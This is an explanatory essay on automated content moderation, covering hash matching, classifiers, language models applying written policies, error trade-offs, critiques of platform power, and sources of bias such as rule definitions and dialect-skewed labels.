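# Automated content moderation: bias, user control and trust

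## How does automated content moderation work?

Content moderation means deciding which posts and accounts may stay on an online service, and on what terms. A few volunteers can moderate a small forum by hand. Facebook and Instagram together carry hundreds of billions of new pieces of content every quarter, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), which is too many for any staff to review. Meta, which owns both services, therefore relies on automated moderation, as do YouTube, TikTok and other large platforms. Software detects posts or accounts that break the rules and acts on them, with or without a person checking the result.

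Some moderation software compares uploads with material the platform has already banned, and some estimates whether a new post breaks a rule. Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach (2020), in *Algorithmic content moderation*, base their account of the field on this difference between matching and prediction. Critics of automated moderation say that it treats some groups' speech worse than others', leaves users little control over what happens to them, and weakens trust in the platforms. Each complaint concerns particular steps between a user uploading a post and the platform deciding what to do with it.

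### One post, from upload to outcome

Suppose a user comments under a friend's film review: "I'll kill you if you spoil the ending." The platform's policy staff have already written a rule against threats of violence, reviewers have labelled thousands of older posts as violating it or not, and engineers have trained a model on those labelled posts. When the comment arrives, the software checks it against lists of known banned material and finds no match. The model then gives the comment a score, say 0.72, for how likely it is to be a threat.

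The score has no effect until the platform sets a threshold above which it acts, and platforms often set more than one. A platform might remove anything above 0.95 at once, send anything between 0.60 and 0.95 to a reviewer, and leave the rest alone. Under these invented settings, the film comment would go to a reviewer. Facebook described a similar system for terrorist content in 2018. According to Gorwa and colleagues, a higher score moved a post up the queue for specialised reviewers, and the software removed a post by itself only when its confidence was very high. *Inside content moderation*, by Stenzel, Mosene and Efferenn, describes much the same division of labour across the industry, where software sorts and acts first and people handle the unclear or sensitive cases. A complaint from another user can also send a post to a reviewer, whatever its score.

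Once a system detects a post, moderation can be hard or soft. Hard moderation removes the post, blocks it at upload or bans the account. Soft moderation leaves the post up but adds a label or warning, or shows it to fewer people. Either kind of detection can lead to either kind of action. Twitter's Quality Filter, for instance, predicted which posts were spam or low in quality. Because the company was reluctant to delete speech, the filter only made those posts less visible, such as by muting notifications.

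After removing a post, the platform normally sends a notice and may offer an appeal. Meta (2026) has added an AI support assistant to Facebook and Instagram that helps users find out why a post was removed, how they can appeal and how their case is progressing. The company leaves the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts to people, but *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that users whose accounts Meta had deleted by mistake often reached only more AI when they contacted the company.

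### Matching known material

Hash matching checks new uploads against files that someone has already judged. Software converts each judged file into a hash, a short string of digits that identifies it, and stores the hash in a database. It then hashes every new upload and compares the hashes, which takes far less computing than comparing whole files. Companies can also exchange hashes without sharing the banned images, as Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) pointed out about terrorist propaganda.

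Platforms use perceptual hashes, which record roughly what a picture looks like, to recognise banned pictures. Cryptographic hashes, which software vendors publish so that customers can check a download for tampering, change completely if a single pixel changes colour, so anyone could get a banned picture past the filter by adding a border. *Perceptual hashing technology*, from the British communications regulator Ofcom, describes a simplified perceptual hash that divides the image into blocks and gives each block a 0 or a 1 depending on whether it is brighter or darker than the average. A watermark in one corner might change a digit or two. Brightening the whole picture a little might change none, because the blocks and the average brighten together.

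Facebook's PDQ, released in 2019, follows the same idea with more refined mathematics, breaking the image down into waves of light and dark. Its hash is 256 bits long, according to *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019), an independent test of the software. To compare two images, the program counts the positions at which their hashes differ. Unrelated pictures differ at about 128 positions, as two runs of 256 coin tosses would, and PDQ's designers treat 30 or fewer as a confident match. PDQ therefore also has a threshold, and loosening it catches more edited copies but also produces more accidental matches. Tolerance for small changes also makes sabotage possible. Gorwa and colleagues describe how an attacker could alter a picture that appears to show banned material until its hash equals that of, say, the Coca-Cola logo. If the altered picture enters the database, the software starts flagging the logo.

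The largest public test of hash matching followed the attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, on 15 March 2019. The gunman streamed the killings on Facebook Live. The broadcast drew fewer than 200 views, and the first user report came 12 minutes after it ended. Facebook took down the original, hashed it and set its software to look for copies. According to *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019), the company removed about 1.5 million videos of the attack in the first 24 hours and blocked more than 1.2 million of those at upload.

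About 300,000 copies therefore got past the filter and came down later. Rosen (2019), in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, attributed this to the variety of versions. Some people edited the footage to defeat the matching, while others filmed a television or recorded their own screen. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct variants and began matching the soundtrack as well, because the sound often stayed recognizable when the picture had changed too much. The success rate of roughly 80 percent covers only the copies that Facebook found.

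Facebook had also made the software's task simpler by banning the video outright, even for people who shared it to raise awareness, so the reason for posting it didn't matter. Copyright is harder to enforce automatically because the uploader's purpose can matter. YouTube's Content ID compares uploads with files that rights holders supply, and lets them choose between taking a matching video down and collecting a share of its advertising revenue. It can recognise a song, even in a live performance, but cannot determine whether the uploader is using it in a parody or a lesson, which the law may allow.

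### Scoring new posts

Matching could not detect the Christchurch broadcast while it was live because no earlier copy existed. To detect new material, platforms use a classifier, a model that scores how likely a post is to break a given rule.

Before classifiers, automated moderation relied on simple lists of forbidden words. These lists blocked harmless words that contained rude ones, such as "association", and users who worked out what was listed could avoid the filter by changing their spelling. Current classifiers learn from labelled examples. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model until its scores match the human labels as closely as possible. The model then applies the same patterns to unlabelled posts. A simple model may use a "bag of words", which records the words in a sentence but ignores their order and grammar. In this form, the film comment looks a lot like a real threat.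 Later models represent each word by the words that usually appear near it. Words with similar meanings get similar representations, so what the model learns about one insult also applies to its near-synonyms.

A classifier's decisions depend on the people who labelled its training examples. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, built Perspective to score "toxic" comments. It trained the original version on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages that paid online workers had labelled for personal attacks. A newspaper that uses Perspective also adopts those workers' idea of an attack, which is one way error rates can come to differ between groups of speakers.

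Classifiers also need a lot of examples. Rosen said Facebook's software missed the Christchurch stream because training takes many thousands of examples, and footage of that kind is rare. He also said that streams of violent video games look similar, and if the software had flagged thousands of them, reviewers might have overlooked the real attack.

### Giving a language model the written policy

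A conventional classifier learns from labelled posts and never receives the rule itself, so when the policy changes, people have to label new examples and engineers have to retrain the model. Newer systems instead give the written policy, with its definitions and exceptions, to a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. The model also receives the post, perhaps the surrounding conversation, and a request for a verdict, sometimes with reasons. Changing the rule can then be as simple as editing the text. If the policy on threats exempts obvious jokes, a model given the film review and the whole exchange has a fair chance of applying the exemption.

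A large model uses much more computing per post than a small classifier, and its verdict can change with the wording of its instructions. The explanation it writes may sound plausible but not accurately describe how it reached the verdict.

In practice, companies combine large language models with the older approach of training on labelled decisions. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that Meta was testing enforcement tools built on large language models. The tools' training material included human reviewers' earlier rulings on appeals, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Financial Times. Meta says in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that it compares each model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers,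 and deploys the model only once it consistently beats the existing methods.

Meta has released good results, all from its own testing. Its systems for detecting adult sexual solicitation caught twice as many violations as review teams did and made over 60 percent fewer mistakes. The new models work in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, while the old ones covered around 80 languages. The average gain across policy areas looks smaller. In internal tests cited by heise online, language models made 13 percent fewer errors than human reviewers and found 10 percent more violations. Critics inside the company say that the rollout is too fast, that the models have blocked or hidden harmless posts, and that Meta lacks adequate measures of how well they perform. Meta rejects the criticism.

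### Thresholds and mistakes

A false positive is an allowed post that the system treats as a violation, and many false positives amount to over-removal. A false negative is a violating post that the system lets through, and many false negatives amount to under-removal. Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rule, and it can be low even when a system seems accurate.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000,000 posts, 1 percent, or 10,000, break a rule. A system that catches 90 percent of the violating posts and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others will correctly flag 9,000 posts and miss 1,000. It will also flag 19,800 of the 990,000 allowed posts, for a total of 28,800 flags. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is therefore about 31 percent. The other 69 percent of flags are wrong because allowed posts outnumber violating ones by 99 to 1.

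Precision falls further as violations become rarer. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) estimates that violent and graphic content made up 0.20 to 0.21 percent of what people viewed on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026. If 0.2 percent of posts broke the rule, the system in the example would have a precision of about 8 percent.

The obvious remedy is to raise the threshold. Suppose that at a stricter setting the system catches 70 percent of the violating posts and wrongly flags 0.2 percent of the rest:

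| Per 1,000,000 posts | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Violating posts flagged | 9,000 | 7,000 |
| Violating posts missed | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Allowed posts flagged | 19,800 | 1,980 |
| Precision | 31% | 78% |

The stricter setting wrongly flags 17,820 fewer posts but misses 2,000 more violations. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed post can do and what happens after a post is flagged. False alarms mostly waste staff time if a reviewer checks every flag before anything happens, but if the system deletes flagged posts automatically, each false alarm silences a user who broke no rules.

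Meta made a similar trade-off in January 2025, when it began to focus its proactive searches on illegal content and the most severe violations. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) said that enforcement mistakes in the United States had halved, while the prevalence of violating content stayed largely unchanged for most problem areas. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* noted the exceptions, a fall in spam removals from 730 million to 366 million from one quarter to the next, and Meta's failure to explain how it calculated the halving. The fall in spam removals is hard to interpret because it could reflect less spam or less effort to find it.

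Meta has since begun publishing its precision, which it put at more than 90 percent on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. By the end of June 2026, it reported around 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram, far above 31 percent. If 1 percent of posts break the rules and a system catches 90 percent of those, it would have to flag fewer than one in a thousand allowed posts to reach 91 percent precision.

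However, the published figure covers the decisions of automated systems and human reviewers together, as Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains. Meta samples the posts it has acted on, has people label them again, and counts how many were violations, so the figure measures agreement with Meta's own reading of its rules. It leaves out the violations that Meta missed, and a global average can conceal much worse results in a particular language. An error rate of 9 percent also means many mistakes at this scale. Meta put wrongful removals in the third quarter of 2025 at less than 0.1 percent of all content, but 0.1 percent of every hundred billion posts is 100 million. Software faults can also affect many users at once. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) disclosed that a bug in late 2025 more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief period.

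### From spam filters to language models

Automated moderation is older than social media. Users of Usenet, a network of discussion groups that predates the web, fought spam with automatic filters, and in 1993 one of them accidentally released a program called Automated Retroactive Minimal Moderation. Wikipedia later used bots against vandalism. Copyright was an early reason for commercial platforms to automate moderation. YouTube began experimenting with content monitoring in 2006, and a lawsuit from the media company Viacom soon put more pressure on it to do so. Content ID grew out of those efforts.

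Shared databases let many companies match uploads against the same material. Microsoft's PhotoDNA lets platforms check uploads against a list of known child abuse images maintained by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American non-profit. Facebook, Google, Twitter and Microsoft set up the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism in 2017, and by 2020 thirteen companies were using its hash database of terrorist material. Early announcements said that a match would not lead to automatic removal. But Gorwa and colleagues note that Facebook's statements after the Christchurch attack showed it had automatically blocked hundreds of thousands of uploads.

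Platforms turned to machine learning in 2017 and 2018, under pressure from European governments that wanted hate speech and terrorist content removed within a day or so. EFF, an American digital-rights group, dates the shift to a 2017 post in which Facebook called its use of AI against extremist content "fairly recent". A year later Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, told the US Senate that of the ISIS and al-Qaeda content Facebook removed, AI flagged 99 percent before any person saw it. Facebook removed 1.9 million pieces of such content in the first quarter of 2018 and more than 7 million in the second.

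In 2020, the pandemic abruptly cut the number of human reviewers at work just as people were spending more time online, and platforms used software to make up for the shortage. EFF argued at the time that the new measures should be transparent, easy to appeal and temporary. Six years later, it describes automation as "the new norm".

WYSU (2025) reported that, by May 2025, Meta was saying language models had begun to outperform people in some policy areas. In March 2026 the company announced that it would rely less on the outside firms that supply many of its reviewers. Meta removed over 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92 percent of them before anyone had reported them, but that percentage doesn't measure automation, because staff may still have made the decisions. According to reporting summarised by heise online, language models had taken over half of Meta's requests for human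 review by mid-2026, and the company wanted them to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year. Those requests are presumably the cases that earlier software could not settle, so the automated share of all Meta's decisions is likely to be higher. Informants put the savings at billions of dollars and said that the main purpose was to help pay for Meta's investment in AI, which Meta denies.

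## What do critics say is wrong with it?

The main academic critics of automated moderation worry about its mistakes, but at least as much about who writes the rules. Better software would therefore answer only part of their criticism, and some of them would object even to a system that applied the rules perfectly.

### Private companies as governors of speech

In *Custodians of the Internet*, the communication scholar Tarleton Gillespie (2018) starts with a photograph that Facebook deliberately removed. In September 2016 the Norwegian journalist Tom Egeland posted an article about pictures that changed the history of warfare. It included *The Terror of War*, Nick Ut's 1972 photograph of a naked girl running from a napalm attack in Vietnam. Facebook deleted the post and suspended Egeland twice. When the newspaper *Aftenposten* reported on the suspensions and ran the photograph, Facebook deleted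 that too, along with copies posted by many Norwegian readers and the prime minister. It restored the picture after more than a week of critical coverage worldwide.

Gillespie thinks a paid reviewer almost certainly decided to delete the post, perhaps after software or another user had flagged it, though much of that coverage treated the deletion as thoughtless, even automatic. Reuters later reported that Facebook's trainers had used this photograph to show reviewers what to remove, because it depicted a naked child in distress who had not consented to the picture. So Facebook had enforced its rule correctly, but many Norwegians thought the rule itself was wrong.

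According to Gillespie's *Platforms Are Not Intermediaries*, platforms have usually presented themselves as open hosts that step in only when they must, partly out of conviction and partly to avoid obligations and legal liability. His book argues instead that "moderation is the essence of platforms, it is the commodity they offer". Anyone can build a website where people may post whatever they like, but it would probably turn into a cesspool and lose its users. A successful platform sells a selection of posts, which it makes by removing some, recommending others and featuring a few.

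Two anecdotes in the book suggest that users and investors also see moderation as part of the product. In 2003 Tila Tequila, an early online celebrity, moved to MySpace after the rival network Friendster deleted her profile for the fifth time, and she brought 40,000 followers with her. In 2016 Google, Salesforce and Disney decided against buying Twitter, and some financial journalists wondered whether harassment on the service had made it unsellable.

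If moderation is the product, a handful of companies are deciding the limits of acceptable public speech. They do so in private, without the public debate and accountability to voters that a legislature would face. Gillespie points out that their staff were mostly white, male, highly educated and American in their assumptions about free speech. He argues that a company so involved in public life has an implicit contract with the public, whatever terms its users have accepted. No court will enforce that contract, so the pressure has to come from public opinion. He wants platforms to share moderation decisions with their users, who so far mostly contribute labour by flagging posts.

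Facebook tried something like this in 2009, when it began letting users veto policy changes if 30 percent of them voted. In 2012 only 0.038 percent did. Most of them opposed the change, but Facebook made it anyway and abolished the veto. Gillespie calls the vote a clumsy first step that the company should have improved on, since hundreds of thousands of people had voted on an obscure data policy. Facebook had about a billion users at the time, so the threshold was some 300 million votes. The episode is therefore weak evidence that users don't want a say, though it is also weak evidence that they would use one.

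In a later article, *Do Not Recommend?*, Gillespie extends the argument to posts that platforms leave up. He describes how YouTube, Facebook, TikTok and others use classifiers to find material that comes close to breaking a rule, and recommend it less or not at all. YouTube announced its version in January 2019. By the end of the year, it reported that Americans were spending 70 percent less time watching such videos through recommendations from channels they did not subscribe to. Outsiders can hardly check the figure, because YouTube defines which videos count. Public debate about moderation is mostly about removals, so the companies have made a second set of speech rules with much less scrutiny.

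### Does scale justify automation?

Companies usually defend automation by pointing to the volume of content. *The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, puts it at 500 million tweets and 720,000 hours of video a day. In *Custodians of the Internet*, Gillespie accepts that platforms of this size, facing these expectations, increasingly demand automation, but he denies that this makes it appropriate. Deciding whether *The Terror of War* is obscene or important requires judging its value and meaning, and communities disagree about these and change their minds. He thinks such decisions "should not be automated, and perhaps cannot be".

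The second half of that sentence is less convincing now that language models can apply a written policy's exceptions and, in Meta's internal tests, make somewhat fewer errors than human reviewers. The first half doesn't depend on error rates, but it doesn't apply to everything platforms remove. Few people think a community needs to deliberate over each copy of a known child abuse image or a fake pharmacy advertisement, so the objection is strongest for speech whose acceptability people dispute.

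Gillespie (2023), in *The Fact of Content Moderation*, adds that researchers need not solve the industry's problems as the industry frames them. Scale is a good example. A platform has more posts than its staff can read because the company chose to let the platform grow faster than its staff. The volume of posts explains why the company automates, but to justify automation the company would also have to show that hiring more people, growing more slowly or letting smaller communities run themselves would have been worse. Growth also leads to disagreements among users about the rules, which hiring more reviewers would not resolve. An essay on scale in the technology magazine Logic describes very large platforms as "qualitatively more complex" than small ones, partly because their users no longer share the same values.

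This argument is more useful for assigning responsibility than for deciding what a platform should do next. Posts will keep arriving no matter who is to blame for their number, and a company that stopped using moderation software would in practice leave most of them unmoderated.

### Opacity, justice and hidden politics

Gorwa and colleagues accept that platforms now need automation, but argue that it could worsen three existing problems with moderation.

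One criticism is that automated moderation is opaque. Years of pressure from researchers, journalists and activists had persuaded Facebook to publish its detailed rules and set up a formal appeals process. Automation could undo much of that progress. In 2020 users had little way of knowing whether software had played a part in a removal. Companies were deliberately vague about how their systems worked, and they closed their databases of banned material even to vetted researchers and trusted auditors. Even the precision figures that Meta now publishes don't show how well the software performs alone.

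Critics say automated moderation can be unjust to some social groups. A hate speech classifier might flag one group's language more often than it should because of its training data and design. Gorwa and colleagues also argue that even a classifier with no errors would affect groups unequally, because somebody has to choose a definition of offence before anyone can measure accuracy. Suppose a platform bans a slur in every context, and its software detects every use of the word and nothing else. The software is 100 percent accurate, but most of the people it silences may belong to the group that the slur targets, if they have reclaimed the word. If the platform instead permitted the word between friends, some members of the group would have to put up with seeing it.

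Facebook once tried to treat all racial categories equally, but its hate speech policy did not protect certain "sub-categories", such as black children. Software that enforced this policy perfectly would have left hate speech against black children online.

Critics also argue that automation makes political choices look technical. Facebook reported that it had proactively removed 99.6 percent of terrorist propaganda, but this figure covered only material related to ISIS and al-Qaeda. It therefore depended on the company's earlier political decision about whom to call a terrorist, even though it looks like a measure of engineering skill. Automation also seems more scientific and impartial than a fallible human reviewer, which makes it easier for a company to present its decisions as non-negotiable.

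Gorwa and colleagues argue that even a perfectly accurate moderation system would be objectionable, because it would hide that somebody had chosen the rules. They compare it with email spam filters. Deciding whether a message is unwanted is difficult and depends on context, but the filters now work so smoothly that hardly anyone thinks about it. Speech rules became a public issue because journalists, researchers and campaigners kept exposing how platforms moderated. If software removed unpleasant posts without fuss, the public might lose interest and companies might face less pressure to let others influence the rules.

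Part of this claim is almost a matter of logic, because accuracy measures agreement with a rule and so cannot show that the rule is fair. That is also true when a human reviewer applies the rule perfectly, so this point alone gives no reason to prefer people to software. But software applies a bad rule quickly and uniformly, whereas a reviewer in one office may quietly make an exception.

The prediction that people would stop paying attention is less certain. Facebook enforced its rule on *The Terror of War* correctly, but the dispute that followed reached the prime minister of Norway and made the company back down. People could challenge the decision because Egeland knew that his post had gone, and because readers could see the photograph elsewhere and judge for themselves. They could still do this with an accurate automated system if it told users about each removal and named the rule,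 but not if it silently recommended their posts to fewer people. The danger therefore comes mainly from secrecy, which companies can practise with or without automation. Human moderation was largely hidden from the public for years.

### Algorithmic censorship as corporate power

In *Algorithmic Censorship by Social Platforms* (2020), Jennifer Cobbe, a law and technology researcher at Cambridge, focuses more on the power that moderation software gives its owners than on how well the software works. She examines fully automated moderation that mostly acts before a post appears. She uses "censorship" as a descriptive term and accepts that some of it is necessary.

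Such a system could examine everything people write, including private messages, whereas human reviewers can examine only a small proportion. It can also look for prohibited material and suppress it unprompted, while human moderators mostly wait for a user to complain. Cobbe argues that this combination could give platforms a power over private communication that no commercial enterprise has ever had. They would use it largely for commercial ends, such as growing, attracting a broad mainstream audience, keeping advertisers happy and convincing lawmakers that regulation is unnecessary.

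Cobbe draws on the philosopher Michel Foucault's account of the panopticon, a prison designed so that inmates never know whether a guard is watching and therefore behave as if one always is. Automated screening removes that uncertainty because software can check every message. Cobbe expects many users to adopt the company's idea of acceptable speech and edit their own posts to fit. She cites research in which stricter moderation led people to censor themselves more.

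Much of this is a warning about what could happen, and Cobbe says that such pervasive control had not yet materialised. Encryption is one obstacle. In Gillespie, Aufderheide and colleagues (2020), *Expanding the debate about content moderation*, Ariadna Matamoros-Fernández describes how WhatsApp, which encrypts messages, used automated moderation on a large scale without reading every private conversation. Its software looked for suspicious account behaviour and scanned unencrypted material such as profile pictures, and the company disabled more than two million accounts a month.

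Platforms also don't always use the power they have. In January 2025, Meta decided to search for fewer kinds of violation, which is the opposite of ever-growing intervention. Yet the change supports Cobbe's central point, since one company changed the practical limits of speech on its services by deciding what its software should look for.

Her account of the companies' motives is harder to test. If suppressing abuse is commercial because it reassures advertisers, and labelling a politician's post is a minor deviation from commercial priorities, few decisions could be evidence against the theory. Gillespie interviewed policy staff at several major platforms and found them genuinely committed to their work. But the argument about power doesn't depend on bad motives, because a well-meaning company that screens billions of messages still decides on its own what to screen them for.

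### The critique as a series of premises

None of these authors sets out the whole critique as a formal argument. Combined, their main claims and the common complaints about bias, control and trust come to this:

1. Large platforms govern much of public speech, and software makes or shapes a growing share of their decisions. (Empirical)
2. The software treats some groups' speech worse than others'. (Empirical: bias)
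3. It leaves users less able to foresee, understand, influence, contest or avoid decisions about their posts. (Empirical: lost control)
4. It makes people trust platforms less. (Empirical: lower trust)
5. Companies that govern public speech owe the public a say in the rules and an account of how they apply them. (Normative: who may set the rules)
6. Automation makes companies less likely to meet that duty, because it extends their reach and makes their choice of rules look technical. (Empirical)

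The conclusion is that large platforms should not automate moderation in the way they now do.

Better engineering, clearer notices or a working appeals process might fix bias, lost control and lower trust. If they did, an argument based only on premises 2 to 4 would fail. Premises 5 and 6 would still support the conclusion, which is why the claim about a perfectly accurate system matters so much to the critique. Someone can accept these two premises without believing that today's classifiers are biased.

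The theoretical texts offer the least support for premise 4. Gillespie suggests that hidden, personalised moderation can weaken people's faith in a shared public space, but he doesn't measure this effect. Only experiments can establish whether people trust a decision less because software made it.

### "Somebody has to moderate"

Platforms cannot avoid moderating. This is an obvious reply to the critics, but it defeats only those who want no moderation at all. The AEI essay argues that even minimalists, who want platforms to remove only illegal content, end up having to moderate, and Gillespie's book opens with the same claim. The reply does not refute premises 1 to 4, because unavoidable decisions can still be biased, hard to contest and widely distrusted.

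A stronger version of the reply appeals to ownership, against premise 5. A libertarian encyclopedia's entry on *content moderation* describes it as private governance that involves property rights and free association as well as speech. A gardening forum may exclude posts that have nothing to do with gardening, and its owner doesn't have to let anyone vote on it. On this argument, the same is true of Facebook.

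Critics answer that people can easily leave the gardening forum. Cobbe argues that a few platforms dominate the web so much that many people would find them difficult or impractical to avoid, although she concedes that alternatives exist nearer the margins. In *Expanding the debate about content moderation*, Gillespie adds that a ban can spread beyond one service. A political commentator may depend on YouTube for an audience, PayPal for payments, Patreon for donations and Mailchimp for a newsletter. Losing any one of these is a nuisance, but losing all of them at once "does begin to approach something like censorship". The premise therefore holds for dominant platforms and for cases where several companies ban the same person at once, but it is weak for a small forum with many rivals.

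The reply also treats moderation as a single job that somebody must do. In *Allocating Responsibility in Content Moderation*, Mulligan and Bamberger divide it into subfunctions and ask whether public or private, human or technological actors should perform each one. A society could, for instance, give an elected or representative body a role in writing rules and leave the search for violations to a company's software. The need for moderation therefore doesn't show that one company must do all of it, and an objection to private rule-making isn't an objection to automated detection itself.

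### Sparing the reviewers

One humane argument for automation is that it can spare people from reviewing violent and abusive material, which can do psychological harm. Cobbe also notes reports that some moderators came to believe the conspiracy theories they were supposed to remove. Many of these workers are outsourced contractors in poorer countries. In 2014 *Wired* described Filipino workers who cleaned up American platforms for a few dollars a day. If people make more of the decisions, as critics may want, they will also have to view more of this material.

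How much automation helps human moderators depends on what the software does. Hash matching helps a great deal, because nobody has to watch the copies it blocks, such as those of the Christchurch video. A classifier that only orders posts in a queue helps much less, because moderators still see the posts most likely to break the rules, and people must label the horrible examples in its training data. Moderators benefit most when the software decides alone, but wrongly accused users then have the least protection.

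Automation protects workers, which changes the argument's conclusion but doesn't make any of its six premises false. The case for automatic removal outweighs the critics' objections for known footage of killings or child abuse, because few people dispute the rule and the harm to reviewers is severe. The benefit is much smaller for satire, political insults or reclaimed slurs, which are less likely to traumatise reviewers and more likely to need human judgement. Writing the rules exposes nobody to violent footage, so protecting workers gives companies no reason to exclude the public from that task.

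### Judging the system instead of the post

Evelyn Douek, a legal scholar at Stanford, thinks both platforms and their critics spend too much time on individual decisions. *Governing Online Speech* (Douek, 2021) begins with Facebook's ban on advertisements for medical masks, which the company announced on 6 March 2020 to stop people from exploiting the pandemic. A month later, the *New York Times* reported that Facebook's automated systems were enforcing the ban too broadly and hampering volunteers who sewed masks for medical workers.

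Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, argues that moderation is closer to mass administration than to a series of small trials, and that the most important decisions come before any particular case. For the mask ban, these would include what the software should look for, how many legitimate advertisements Facebook was prepared to lose, and how soon anyone would check. In her view, regulators wrongly borrow their model from the courts and try to make platforms accountable by giving users more procedural rights. At the scale of a large platform, she writes, the result is "accountability theatre". Letting each volunteer appeal would be a remedy of this kind.

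The public learns little about such choices from appeals. *A systemic (not individual) approach to content moderation* (2022), a post on Cory Doctorow's blog Pluralistic that summarizes Douek's argument, mentions a platform that removed history videos while trying to remove Holocaust denial. A teacher who appealed might get one video back without anyone learning how many others the same setting had removed. Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews, describes Douek's alternative as learning from administrative law, with audits of whole systems, better access to data and a separation of functions inside the companies.

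Klonick (2023), in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, replies that Douek is attacking a view nobody holds. Douek bases her "standard picture" of earlier scholarship on eight works, including Gillespie's *Custodians of the Internet*, which already describes moderation as a technical and institutional system. Klonick also objects to choosing between systems and individual cases, arguing that individual decisions are part of the system and that playing them down could endanger user protections that campaigners worked hard to win.

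Douek's argument implies that testing the premise about bias (2) requires rates of error and removal across many posts. A list of outrageous removals cannot show that a system treats a group worse, because any system of this size will produce them for every group. The premise therefore survives only as a claim about rates. The same holds for trust (4), where one famous mistake reveals little about how most users regard a platform.

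The premise about lost control (3) needs the most revision, because users can lack control over their own case, over the system, or over both. If Douek is right, a fast and fair appeals process could give one user a remedy while leaving users as a group with no influence over the settings that caused the problem. But Klonick is right that a user whose account has disappeared still needs a remedy, and an audit published the following year won't restore the account.

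The criticisms strengthen premises 5 and 6. Gorwa and colleagues expect automation to make choices about thresholds, training labels and enforcement priorities look like mere engineering, and Douek's reforms assume that companies should have to answer for those choices. To hold them to account, Douek favours a new government agency that would oversee the least visible parts of moderation and develop more specific standards, but Klonick regards that as a far from modest form of state control over online speech. Premise 5 gives the public a claim to a say in the rules, but it doesn't establish that a government regulator is the right body to exercise that claim.

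## How does bias get into a moderation system?

A biased moderation system may flag one group's harmless posts more often than another's, or miss more of the abuse aimed at that group. Even when no engineer is prejudiced, bias can come from the wording of a rule, the people who label examples, the choice of examples, a shortage of data in some languages, the threshold for flagging posts, or the way developers train large language models. Engineers need to know where the bias began before they can remove it, because rewriting a rule won't help if the classifier mistakes a dialect for abuse.

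### The rule

In 2017 Facebook was training its reviewers with a slide that listed female drivers, black children and white men. Reviewers were asked which group the company's rules protected from hate speech, and the correct answer was white men. Angwin and Grassegger (2017) described the slide and other internal documents in *Facebook's secret censorship rules protect white men from hate speech*, written for the non-profit newsroom ProPublica.

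Bias can enter a moderation system through the way its rules define a protected group. Facebook removed attacks on people for their race, sex, religion and several other protected traits. It protected groups defined by two of these traits, such as white men, but not "subsets" defined by one protected and one unprotected trait. Age and driving were unprotected, so users could attack black children and female drivers more freely. This rule explained two decisions. Facebook left up a post in which Clay Higgins, a US congressman, called for the killing of "radicalized" Muslims, because radicalized Muslims were a subset. It removed a post by the Black Lives Matter activist Didi Delgado that called all white people racist, and disabled her account for seven days.

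Facebook apparently didn't intend to expose black children to abuse. A person familiar with the decision told the reporters that some subsets, such as female drivers, had not seemed especially sensitive, and that the default was to allow speech. Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of global policy, said the company aimed to apply consistent standards worldwide. The rule did treat every race identically, but Danielle Citron, a law professor, objected that such colour-blindness protects the people who need protection least.

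People applied this rule in 2017, but software trained on their decisions or built from the written policy would have reproduced it. According to ProPublica's *Facebook's Uneven Enforcement of Hate Speech Rules*, Facebook added age to its list after the report, but poor children and Indian taxi drivers remained unprotected subsets. Meta's current policy, *Hateful conduct*, protects age when a post mentions it together with another protected trait, and gives occupation some protection on the same condition.

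Some differences in how groups are treated now come from Meta's rule itself, before any software applies it. Meta loosened the rule in January 2025, and Axios' *Meta's new policies open gate to hate* (2025) reported that users could now compare women to household objects and call a transgender person "it". The rule also bans insults that allege mental illness on the basis of a protected trait, but allows them when they concern gender or sexual orientation, so a post can call gay people mentally ill but not Catholics. Meta justifies the exception by pointing to political and religious debate about homosexuality and transgender people.

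### The labels

The people who label a classifier's training examples may misread a dialect they don't speak. Many Black Americans and some other people use African American English, which includes harmless expressions that outsiders often find rude. In 2019, Jigsaw's scoring tool, Perspective, gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6 percent and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95 percent.

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, looked for the origin of such scores in two collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets that researchers often use to train hate speech classifiers. Paid online workers had labelled all the tweets. Separate software estimated from each tweet's wording how likely it was to be in African American English. The more a tweet resembled the dialect, the more likely the workers were to have called it offensive or abusive.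 The correlations were 0.42 for "offensive" in the smaller collection and 0.35 for "abusive" in the larger one, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection. The one trained on the smaller collection mislabeled 46.3 percent of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0 percent of those in English typical of white users. The other classifier's rates of false "abusive" labels were 26.0 and 4.5 percent. Overall accuracy would have hidden the problem, since the first classifier agreed with the workers on 94.3 percent of tweets in African American English and only 87.5 percent of the others. The workers had called the great majority of the tweets in the dialect offensive, so a classifier that labels nearly all of them offensive will usually match the workers.

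These results don't show that the workers were wrong. The smaller collection began with a search for terms from a database of hate speech, so its tweets were not typical of either dialect. Sap and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment on the labelling itself, asking workers whether each of 1,351 tweets could offend anyone. Some workers saw only the tweet, others also learned its likely dialect, and a third group was prompted to think about the author's likely race. Five people in each condition judged each tweet.

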